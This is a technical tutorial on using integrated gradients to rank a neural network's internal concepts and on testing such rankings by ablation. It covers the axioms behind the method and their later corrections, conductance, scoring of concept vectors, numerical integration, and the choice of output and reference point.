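# Ranking a model's internal concepts with integrated gradients, and testing the ranking by ablation

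## Concepts, influence and faithfulness: what is ranked and what is tested

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a neural network's output among the things that produced it. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published it in 2017 to score how much each input, such as a pixel of a photograph or a word of a sentence, contributed to a prediction. Researchers now also apply it inside the network to concepts, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something a person can name, such as stripes, fur or a plural subject. Integrated gradients gives each concept an attribution score, and sorting the scores ranks the concepts by influence. To test the ranking, researchers switch off the top concepts and check whether the output changes more than it does when they switch off the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

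### Activations, logits and gradients

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The list a layer outputs for a given input is called its activation, written h. The last layer outputs logits, one score for each possible answer, such as each class of image or each word that could come next. A final step turns the logits into probabilities.

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as a number inside the network changes. If raising the number by 0.01 raises a logit by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Computing gradients takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network yields them for every number in an activation. However, they are only accurate for small changes. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes the problem of saturation, where the output can flatten out and leave the gradient close to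 zero even for something that matters. Integrated gradients addresses this by combining gradients from many points along a path from a reference point, which represents absence, to the actual activation.

### Rewriting an activation as a sum of concepts

The single numbers in an activation, called neurons, are less suited to ranking than they seem, because many of them respond to several things that people see as unrelated. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such neurons polysemantic in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They define a concept broadly, as a distinct and reusable unit of information that need not match any human category, but note that most research deals with concepts people can readily understand.

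To get at concepts that neurons mix together, researchers look for directions. A direction d is a fixed list of numbers, as long as the activation itself, and the activation then becomes a weighted sum:

h = c1·d1 + c2·d2 + ... + cn·dn + error

The set of directions is called the dictionary. Each coefficient c measures how strongly its concept is present in this one activation, and the error term is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct. For example, if (1, 0, 0) stands for fur and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for grass, the toy activation (2, 0.68, 0.74) has coefficients of 2 for fur and 1 for grass, with an error of (0, 0.08, −0.06).

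Directions come from four main sources. One is the concept activation vector from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). To find the direction for "striped", an analyst runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times against different random pictures and discard concepts whose results do not hold up. The analyst has to know beforehand which concepts to look for, and a handful of these vectors will not usually add up to the whole activation.

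Matrix factorization finds concepts without labelled examples. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) stacks the activations of many images into a matrix A and approximates it with two smaller matrices, A ≈ UVᵀ, where V holds the directions and U the coefficients. Several earlier methods differ only in the constraints they put on U and V. K-means clustering allows only one concept per activation. Principal component analysis reconstructs the activations best, but it can miss a concept that never varies, such as the dog's head in a set of dog pictures. Non-negative matrix factorization, which rules out negative numbers, reconstructed them nearly as well on the image classifier ResNet50 (relative error 0.57 against 0.54), and its directions shifted much less when Fel and colleagues extracted them again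 from other subsets of the data. With errors this large, the directions from both methods still leave out a good deal of the activation.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Its training penalises large coefficients as well as poor reconstruction, which pushes most coefficients to zero. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the small language model Pythia-70M, each with 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers. The error terms, the parts of the activations that the features failed to reconstruct, still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues keep these terms and rank them beside the features, because removing them from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, severely degraded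 the model's performance.

The remaining option is to use single neurons, so that the coefficients are just the numbers in the activation and there is no error term. Researchers disagree about whether neurons are good enough. On the grammar task of matching a verb to its subject, Marks and colleagues could explain most of Pythia-70M's performance with fewer than 100 features and error terms, but needed around 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, explain much of this gap by where the neurons are read. In Llama 3.1 8B, they needed about a hundredth as many neurons when they read the values inside each MLP block (the part of a layer that processes every token separately) before the block's final projection instead of after it. A different attribution method closed the rest of the gap. *MIB*, a benchmark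 for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), also found sparse autoencoder features no better than neurons at isolating the variables a task depends on. Sparse autoencoders have a stronger case on readability, because crowdworkers rated the features of Marks and colleagues as clearly easier to interpret than neurons.

### A concept can be present and go unused

When an image classifier is given a photograph of a St Bernard standing on grass, the grass concept may be needed to reconstruct the activation as a weighted sum of concepts, yet make no difference to whether the classifier answers "St Bernard". Fel and colleagues use this example to distinguish extracting concepts from measuring their influence on the prediction. Extraction finds directions that reconstruct the activation well, but this doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends on them.

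Research on probes found the same gap. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to see whether they can predict a property from a model's activations. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's representations and measured the damage to its behaviour. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a related 2021 result by Ravichander and colleagues, that probes can reach high accuracy on properties the model does not need.

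*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a starker case in language models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task from the activations with 100% accuracy, but changing the activation at any single position transferred the task to a new prompt 0% of the time. Transfer did appear when the experimenters intervened at nearly all positions together, so the information was in use but spread across positions. A concept whose removal in one place changes nothing may still matter in combination with others.

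Coefficients alone are therefore a poor basis for a ranking. Suppose grass has a coefficient of 4 and fur has a coefficient of 2, and the gradient of the "St Bernard" logit is 0.1 with respect to grass and 3 with respect to fur. Grass ranks first by coefficient, but multiplying each coefficient by its gradient gives fur a score of 6 and grass a score of 0.4. This product is the simplest score of influence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives it as a straight-line approximation of the output and recommends treating high scores as a shortlist to check by intervening on the network.

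### Influence as the answer to a counterfactual question

What would the output have been if this coefficient had taken another value, with the input left as it was? The influence of a concept is the answer to that question. Marks and colleagues write it, for an output measure m, an input x and an internal quantity a, as

effect = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

The "do" comes from the theory of causal inference and means that the experimenter sets a to the value a′ directly and lets the rest of the network recompute. In their example, x is "The teacher", and m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The experimenter runs the model on "The teacher" but gives one neuron the value it has for "The teachers". If m changes a lot, the neuron strongly influences the choice between the two verbs for this pair of inputs.

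Ablation replaces the coefficient with a value a′ that is meant to carry no information, such as zero or the coefficient's average over a dataset. The result depends on which value is used, and Mueller and colleagues show that this choice can even change which task the experiment tests. In one of their tasks, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the replacement values come from a prompt with a random name in it, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over a random one, not how it produces the right name in the first place. A claim that a concept is influential is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which value replaced the coefficient and which output was measured.

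Intervening separately on thousands of concepts is slow. Gradient scores estimate all the effects together, and the method Marks and colleagues describe that requires the least compute needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many concepts there are. But these scores are only estimates, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) caution in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, which become causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state. With internal concepts, the experimenter can check the estimate directly by changing the coefficient and observing the result.

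### Rankings for one input and for a whole class

An attribution score applies to a single input, so a ranking for one photograph may not hold for another. To score a concept for a whole class, Kim and colleagues compute the fraction of the class's images for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the class logit. This score depends only on the sign of the change, so a concept that raises the logit very slightly in every image gets the highest possible score.

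Fel and colleagues examine how concept scores vary from image to image. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. In images where "pile of round, yellow objects" ranked first, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. A class-wide ranking would rank peel texture first and would not show this weakness.

### Faithful and plausible rankings

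Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish how plausible an explanation is to people from how faithful it is, meaning how accurately it reflects the way the model arrived at its output. The literature often conflates the two. A ranking of concepts is faithful if its order matches how much each concept affects the output under a stated intervention, which can be measured. If a classifier recognizes a St Bernard mainly from the grass in the picture, a ranking with fur and drooping ears at the top would be plausible but not faithful.

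Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would have no connection to the model's computation. One test that avoids human judgement is erasure, which involves deleting what the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness graded by degree rather than judged yes or no because, they argue, any explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere.

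The degree of faithfulness depends on the test. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), criteria differ in the inputs they compare, how they assess the model's response and how they combine the results, and they can rank the same explanations differently. The degree also depends on which model's output is tested. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies integrated gradients and SHAP to sparse autoencoder features and uses the effects of interventions as the ground truth. The scores explain the prediction of a probe that takes these features as input, so they are only indirect evidence about the language model's own output.

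### Two words with double meanings

"Faithfulness" is also the name of a score for circuits, meaning subsets of a network's components that are supposed to carry out a task. Marks and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues and Arora and colleagues all use the formula

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the output measure for the full model, m(C) the same measure when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) the measure when everything is. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit alone 3 and the fully ablated model 0, the score is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers often define the term ad hoc, some to find components that help performance and others to find any component with an effect, helpful or harmful. Note too that the formula grades a set. Shuffle the ranking inside the circuit and the score stays the same.

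"Baseline" can mean the starting activation from which integrated gradients measures change, though "reference point" is a less confusing name. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred image among the usual choices. "Baseline" can also mean the result of removing concepts in random order, which is used to evaluate a ranking. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026), for example, compares a gradient ranking of visual concepts with a "random baseline".

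### The whole procedure

The experimenter picks a layer, a dictionary and an output, computes an attribution score for every concept, and ranks the concepts by score. The experimenter then ablates the top k concepts, lets the network recompute, records the change in the output, and repeats this for larger k. The same is done with random sets of k concepts, and the ranking passes if ablating its top k changes the output clearly more than ablating the random sets. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports such a comparison for a classifier that computes its answer from a list of concepts. Removing the top three concepts cut accuracy to 12.87%, compared with 47.80% after removing three chosen at random from concepts that also contributed positively.

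## Calculating integrated gradients for internal concepts

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem of saturation with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function f therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. If the input is x = 2 and the reference point is x = 0, the output rises from 0 to 1 between them. Only x can account for this rise, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so multiplying the gradient by x also gives 0.

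Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

### The formula

For a network output F with several inputs, an actual input x and a reference point x′, the score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

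The first factor is the difference between the input's actual value and its reference value. As α runs from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves along the straight line from the reference point x′ to the actual point x. At α = 0.25, every input is a quarter of the way from its reference value to its actual value. The partial derivative is the slope of F with respect to input i at that point, and the integral averages this slope along the line. The score is the difference times the average slope, and it is negative if moving the input away from its reference value lowered the output. An input that equals its reference value scores 0 whatever its role in the network, which is one reason the choice of reference point matters.

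### Why the scores add up

Completeness is the property that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). To derive it, write G(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, the slope of G is

G′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

We now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes G(1) − G(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the scores, because each term integrates to one IGᵢ.

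The theorem requires G to be reasonably smooth, and a network with ReLUs has kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak and prove a version that covers common networks. Their version requires that F never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and that it have a gradient at almost every point on the line. The line can therefore cross a kink but can't run along one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x1, x2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two inputs are equal at every point on this line, so neither partial derivative exists and integrated gradients is undefined.

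Completeness ties the sum of the scores to the effect of moving everything to its reference value at once. An arbitrary division of that sum could also satisfy completeness.

### The other axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues narrowed down the division with axioms, meaning properties that any attribution method ought to have. They had considered testing methods empirically, for instance by altering the top-scoring pixels and measuring the drop in the output. But they found that no such test could separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the effects of feeding the model unnatural data. Besides completeness, their axioms are:

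- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference point differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this in the example above.
- Dummy, which the 2017 paper lists as a second part of sensitivity: a variable that F does not depend on gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they are built.
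- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two variables never changes F, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values at the reference point, they get equal scores.

Two well-known methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) with ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)). The two formulas always give the same result, but at x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, each method's scores for x1 and x2 depend on which formula is used. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, gives 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 for both formulas, because it only uses gradients of the overall function, which do not depend on how the function is written.

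### Is integrated gradients the only method that qualifies?

The straight line is one of many paths from the reference point to the input. Integrating along a different path gives another "path method", and its scores add up to the same total. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x1·x2 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where x1's score is the area under the path and x2's score is the area above it. The straight line gives each variable 0.5, while a path that bows to one side gives one of them more.

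In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They took this from a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about how to share the cost of a project among its users. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry, but acknowledged that averages over several paths can satisfy all these conditions too. The Shapley-Shubik method, for example, switches the inputs from reference to actual value one at a time and averages over every possible order. For min(x1, x2) with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, it gives each input 0.5, whereas integrated gradients gives the whole 1 to x1 because x1 is the smaller input all along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

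Both claims are false as stated. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight whenever the two variables have equal values at the start and equal values at the end, and curved otherwise. Symmetry preservation only applies in the equal case, so this method satisfies it without being integrated gradients. They called their construction artificial and didn't consider it a reason to give up the straight path.

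The other claim is flawed because it borrows a theorem whose assumptions don't hold for neural networks. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, observe that the theorem deals with costs that never fall when demand rises and shares of cost that are never negative, whereas an input to a neural network can lower the output. Without these restrictions, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For F = x1·x2 at the input (0.5, 1), one such path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), then back to (0.5, 1). It gives scores of −0.5 for x1 and 1 for x2, which correctly add up to 0.5, but x1's score is negative even though raising x1 never lowers F. Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if no input lowers F by moving from its reference value towards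 its actual value. With this axiom, the qualifying methods are exactly the averages over paths that never double back.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then repaired the case for integrated gradients itself, by finding four sets of conditions that it alone satisfies:

- It follows a single path that never doubles back, preserves symmetry, and gives the same scores when an input is converted to other units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius (affine scale invariance).
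- It satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality means that if F depends only on the sum of the inputs, the scores are proportional to the inputs when the reference point is zero.
- It satisfies linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity, which requires that an input with a steeper slope everywhere gets at least as high a score per unit of distance. Networks with kinks need a slightly adapted version.
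- It divides the value of a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, and its scores for a smooth function are the limit of its scores for the function's polynomial approximations.

The last set shows most clearly how integrated gradients divides the total among the inputs. If F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, both inputs are 2, and the reference point is zero, the Shapley method gives each input half of the total, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the integrated gradients division fairer, but they doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose.

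None of these axioms covers removing some inputs while keeping the rest. The uniqueness results are a reason to prefer integrated gradients over other ways of dividing the total, but they don't show that the resulting order matches the effects of ablation.

### From inputs to concept coefficients

To score concepts, treat the coefficients as the inputs. The relevant network is then only the part after the chosen layer, and F(h) is the output as a function of the activation h. As before, h = c1·d1 + ... + cn·dn + e, where e is the error term. The reference point has coefficients c′ and an error term e′, which in the simplest case are all zero. Every coefficient now moves in a straight line from its reference value to its actual value:

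cᵢ(α) = cᵢ′ + α(cᵢ − cᵢ′)

The error term changes in the same way, so the activation h(α) moves in a straight line from h′ to h. If the coefficients come from a sparse autoencoder, the experimenter sets them directly instead of rerunning the autoencoder on the intermediate activations.

What remains is the slope of F with respect to one coefficient. Raising cᵢ by a small amount moves the activation by that amount times dᵢ, so by the chain rule the slope is dᵢ · ∇F, the dot product of the concept's direction with the gradient of F with respect to the activation. The score of concept i is

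IGᵢ = (cᵢ − cᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ dᵢ · ∇F(h(α)) dα

and the error term gets a score of its own:

IG(error) = ∫₀¹ (e − e′) · ∇F(h(α)) dα

The activation (2, 0.68, 0.74) from the earlier example has coefficients of 2 for fur and 1 for grass, and an error of (0, 0.08, −0.06). If ∇F is (3, 0.1, 0.05) everywhere on the path, the slope is 3 for fur, whose direction is (1, 0, 0), and 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1 for grass, whose direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8). With zero as the reference point, fur scores 6, grass 0.1 and the error term 0.005. These scores add up to 6.105, the full change in F.

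Without the error term, the scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output. Fel and colleagues apply integrated gradients to coefficients, but pass the reconstructed activation through the rest of the network instead of the original one. Their scores therefore add up to the change in the output for the reconstruction, which may differ from the change in the model's actual output. Ranking the error term alongside the concepts shows how much of the output the dictionary fails to explain. A high score for the error term means the ranking of named concepts is missing something important.

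The formula that Fel and colleagues print also has a problem. It evaluates the gradient at u′α + (1 − α)(u − u′), where u stands for the coefficients and u′ for their reference values. This gives the straight path between u′ and u only if u′ is zero. With u = 3 and u′ = 1, the path runs between 2 and 1 and never reaches the actual value of 3. The 2017 form, u′ + α(u − u′), gives the straight path for any reference point.

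The length of a concept's direction is often arbitrary, because doubling dᵢ and halving cᵢ gives the same activation. Affine scale invariance guarantees that this rescaling doesn't change the concept's score. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on attribution between hidden layers, proposes a further axiom about the choice of axes. It argues that hidden layers have no natural set of axes, so a method should behave sensibly when someone rotates them. If one of the new axes points exactly along the activation, that axis should get the whole score and the others nothing. The post's proof sketch concludes that only integrated gradients satisfies both this axiom and the earlier ones, but it starts from the 2017 claim about path methods and so needs the same repair.

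Under this axiom, a dictionary could give the full score for any single input to one direction, that of the activation itself, and we would learn nothing from it. This problem comes up in the discussion below the post. The scores are informative only if the dictionary uses the same few directions to rebuild the activations of many different inputs.

### An example with four concepts

Consider a model whose output depends on four concepts:

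F = 2·min(1, c1 + c2) + 1.5·c3 + 0.25·c4

All four coefficients are 1 and the reference point is 0, so F rises from 0 to 3.75. The first two concepts are redundant because either one at full strength adds 2 to the output, and together they can add no more than 2.

At the input, c1 + c2 is 2, well above the limit of 1, so a small change in c1 or c2 has no effect and both gradients are 0. Along the path, c1 and c2 both equal α, so their sum stays below 1 until α reaches 0.5. Each gradient is 2 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so it averages 1. The other two concepts have constant gradients.

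| Concept | Gradient at the input | Gradient × coefficient | Average gradient on the path | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| c4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum | | 1.75 | | 3.75 |

Gradient times coefficient ranks c1 and c2 last, below the nearly irrelevant c4, and leaves 2 of the output's 3.75 unexplained. Integrated gradients ranks c3 first, then c1 and c2 tied, then c4. The score of 1 for c1 is its share of the joint contribution of c1 and c2, not the amount the output would fall if c1 alone were removed. With c2 still in place, F would stay at 3.75.

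### Conductance, or following the input

The first extension of integrated gradients to the inside of a network used a different path. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, kept the straight line between inputs, for example from a black image to a photograph, and asked how much of the pixels' scores flows through a given hidden unit y. They called this amount the unit's conductance:

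Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Here xᵢ is a pixel, and both derivatives are evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, the conductances of all the units in a layer again add up to F(x) − F(x′).

The sum over pixels can be simplified. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives that total conductance is itself a path method, and Lundstrom and colleagues write it out as

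Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

As the image fades in from black, the unit's value y traces a curve, and conductance adds up the gradient along this curve. This form is also quicker to compute, because it needs only the change in y between steps, not the derivative of every unit with respect to every pixel. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of curve through the hidden layer to train networks whose attributions stay stable under small changes to the input. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies the idea to a cross-encoder, a model that judges how well a document answers a search query.

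The curve can change the ranking. Suppose that in the four-concept example c1 appears early as the image fades in and reaches 1 before c2 starts to rise. Then c1 uses up the whole limit and scores 2, while c2 scores 0. The total is still 3.75, but c1 now ranks above c3. A concept's attribution score is therefore incomplete unless the path is stated. The straight line between coefficients treats concepts that play the same role alike, but it may pass through activations that the network never produces. The curve avoids this problem, though its activations come from half-faded images, which are themselves unusual.

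Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of hidden units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. For each of 100 images, they removed filters one at a time, starting with the highest conductance, until the classifier changed its answer. They had to remove 3.7 filters on average, and more than ten for only three images. They also tested internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path but does not multiply it by the change in the unit's value. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the answer for only 5 of the 100 images.

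Leaving out the change in value can give the wrong sign. If a hidden unit computes y = −x and the output is y, then moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. Internal influence gives the unit +1, because the gradient of the output with respect to the unit is positive, while conductance gives it −1.

In another test, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time and correlated the drop in the logit with each score. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for the plain activation. Gradient times activation did better, at 0.92, which they had expected because removing a single filter is much like taking a gradient in one large step. Conductance did better when they used the scores to choose filters for a whole class. Using the five best filters from each method, simple classifiers told sets of five classes apart with an average accuracy of 69%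 for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were 88% and 84%.

The benefit also depends on the layer. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked units in a ResNet-152 classifier by their average conductance over the training images, then switched them off in that order. In a convolutional layer, switching off the top units first quickly destroyed the classifier's accuracy. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. They attribute this to importance being spread evenly over the layer's units, because the layer has to separate 1,000 classes.

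### Scores for concept activation vectors

Concept activation vectors, which analysts learn from examples, usually do not add up to the activation, so the method above has no coefficients to start from. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, get around this by projection. They measure how far the activation has moved from the reference point in the direction of the concept vector v, and multiply this distance by the average slope of the output in the same direction:

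score = ((h − h′) · v) × ∫₀¹ v · ∇F(h(α)) dα

This lets an analyst score a single concept without a dictionary, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness, as Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the activation moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the output is its first number, so the total change is 1. A concept vector of (1, 0) scores 1. A second vector of (0.8, 0.6), which partly overlaps with the first, scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the two scores sum to 1.64 instead of 1. If the same two vectors are used as a dictionary, the activation has coefficients of 1 and 0, and the scores are 1 and 0.

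If the reference point h′ is the activation h with some amount of the concept vector subtracted and nothing else changed, the score equals F(h) − F(h′). This is the effect of the ablation, so no integral is needed. With other reference points, the score differs from the ablation effect only because other concepts usually also change along the path.

Schrouff and colleagues also showed that their score corrects a fault in the original concept scores by Kim and colleagues, which can rate an irrelevant concept as significant. The original scores count how often a small step towards the concept raises the logit. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, with colours that had nothing to do with the answer. The original score rated colour as significant in two of the network's three layers, while the integrated version did not rate it as significant.

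*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) combines the two techniques differently. It first computes integrated gradients, from a baseline of zero, for every position in a layer's feature maps, the grids of values that show where each filter responds. For classifiers with more than two classes, it discards the negative scores and rescales the rest. A concept's score is then a weighted sum of the remaining scores, with more weight for filters that respond to the concept and for places in the image where it appears. When a classifier mislabeled a photograph of an ox as a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

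De Santis and colleagues do not assume that the scores of different concepts add up, since concepts may overlap. They also drop negative scores, so a concept that is evidence against a class can score no lower than zero. The scores can still be ranked, but the ranking reflects only how much positive evidence lies where each concept is. It cannot show which concepts lowered the output.

### Computing the scores

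A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps. For a dictionary with an error term, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the input and record the activation h at the chosen layer and the output F(h).
2. Rewrite h as coefficients, directions and an error term.
3. Choose the reference point h′, with its own coefficients and error term, and record F(h′).
4. For each k from 1 to m, put the activation h′ + (k/m)(h − h′) into the layer, run the rest of the model, and compute the gradient of F with respect to the activation.
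5. Average the m gradients.
6. For each concept, take the dot product of its direction with the average gradient and multiply it by cᵢ − cᵢ′. For the error term, take the dot product of e − e′ with the average gradient.
7. Add up all the scores and compare the sum with F(h) − F(h′). If they are too far apart, increase m and go back to step 4.
8. Sort the concepts by score.

The model runs only in steps 1, 3 and 4, so the compute needed depends mainly on the number of integration steps and hardly on the number of concepts. Once the average gradient is known, each further concept takes one dot product. If the chosen layer comes just before the logits, the output is a weighted sum of the activation's components, so the gradient is the same everywhere and one integration step is enough.

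Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps generally brought the sum to within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. De Santis and colleagues always use 300 steps and the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step.

In the four-concept example, using too few steps distorts the scores. With ten steps, the sum uses the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For c1 and c2, the gradient is 2 at the first four of these points. At α = 0.5 the path reaches the kink, where the gradient does not exist and software returns a value by convention. If that value is 0, c1 and c2 each score 4 × 2 / 10 = 0.8 instead of 1. The scores then add up to 3.35, which is 0.4 less than the total needed to pass the completeness check. With 20 steps the gap is 0.2, and with 100 steps it is 0.04.

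The error doesn't change the order of the concepts here, but if c3 had a weight of 0.9 instead of 1.5, ten steps would wrongly rank it above c1 and c2. Concepts with close scores therefore need more steps than the 5% rule suggests.

The check only detects errors in the integral. For any dictionary, the scores, including the error term's, add up to the dot product of h − h′ with the average gradient, so the check can't distinguish a dictionary of meaningless directions from a good one. The curved path that gave c1 a score of 2 and c2 a score of 0 would also pass.

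## Choosing the output, the reference point and the way scores are combined

Integrated gradients divides a single number among the concepts, but a model outputs a logit for every possible answer. The experimenter therefore has to decide which quantity to explain, then choose a reference point, a path, and a way to combine scores from different tokens and examples. Each choice can change the ranking of the concepts.

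### The output

Suppose a language model has read "The parents" and can continue with "are", "is" or "who". Two concepts are active, each with a coefficient of 1 and a reference value of 0. "A verb comes next" adds 2 to the logits of both verbs. "The subject is plural" adds 1 to the logit of "are" and takes 1 away from the logit of "is". All three logits are 0 at the reference point. At the actual input they are 3 for "are", 1 for "is" and 0 for "who". The scores depend on the output:

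| Output | "A verb comes next" | "The subject is plural" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "are" | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Log-probability of "are" | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Divergence over all answers (sign reversed) | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The simplest output to choose is the logit of one answer, and using it ranks the concept "a verb comes next" first. But only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a concept that added 5 to every logit would top this ranking without changing any probability.

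A logit difference cancels any effect common to both answers. By the linearity axiom, a concept's score for the difference is its score for the first answer minus its score for the second, so "a verb comes next" gets 2 − 2 = 0 and "the subject is plural" gets 1 − (−1) = 2. This suits tasks with one obvious wrong answer, such as verb agreement, where Arora and colleagues subtract the logit of the wrong verb form from that of the right one. But concepts the model needs to produce any verb drop out of the ranking. For questions about state capitals, which have no single obvious wrong answer, Arora and colleagues use the sum of the five highest logits. This sum also gives high scores to concepts that raise all the likely answers together without favouring the right one.

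The log-probability takes every rival answer into account, so the experimenter doesn't have to pick one. If zⱼ is the logit of answer j and pⱼ its probability, the gradient is

∇ log p(are) = Σⱼ pⱼ × ∇(z(are) − zⱼ)

This is an average over all the logit differences, with the most weight on the most likely alternatives to "are". The term for "are" itself is zero, so the gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of "are" approaches 1. If the model ends up giving "are" a probability close to 1, most of a concept's score comes from the part of the path where that probability was still well below 1. Plain probabilities saturate in the same way, but their scores are in percentage points, which are easier to read.

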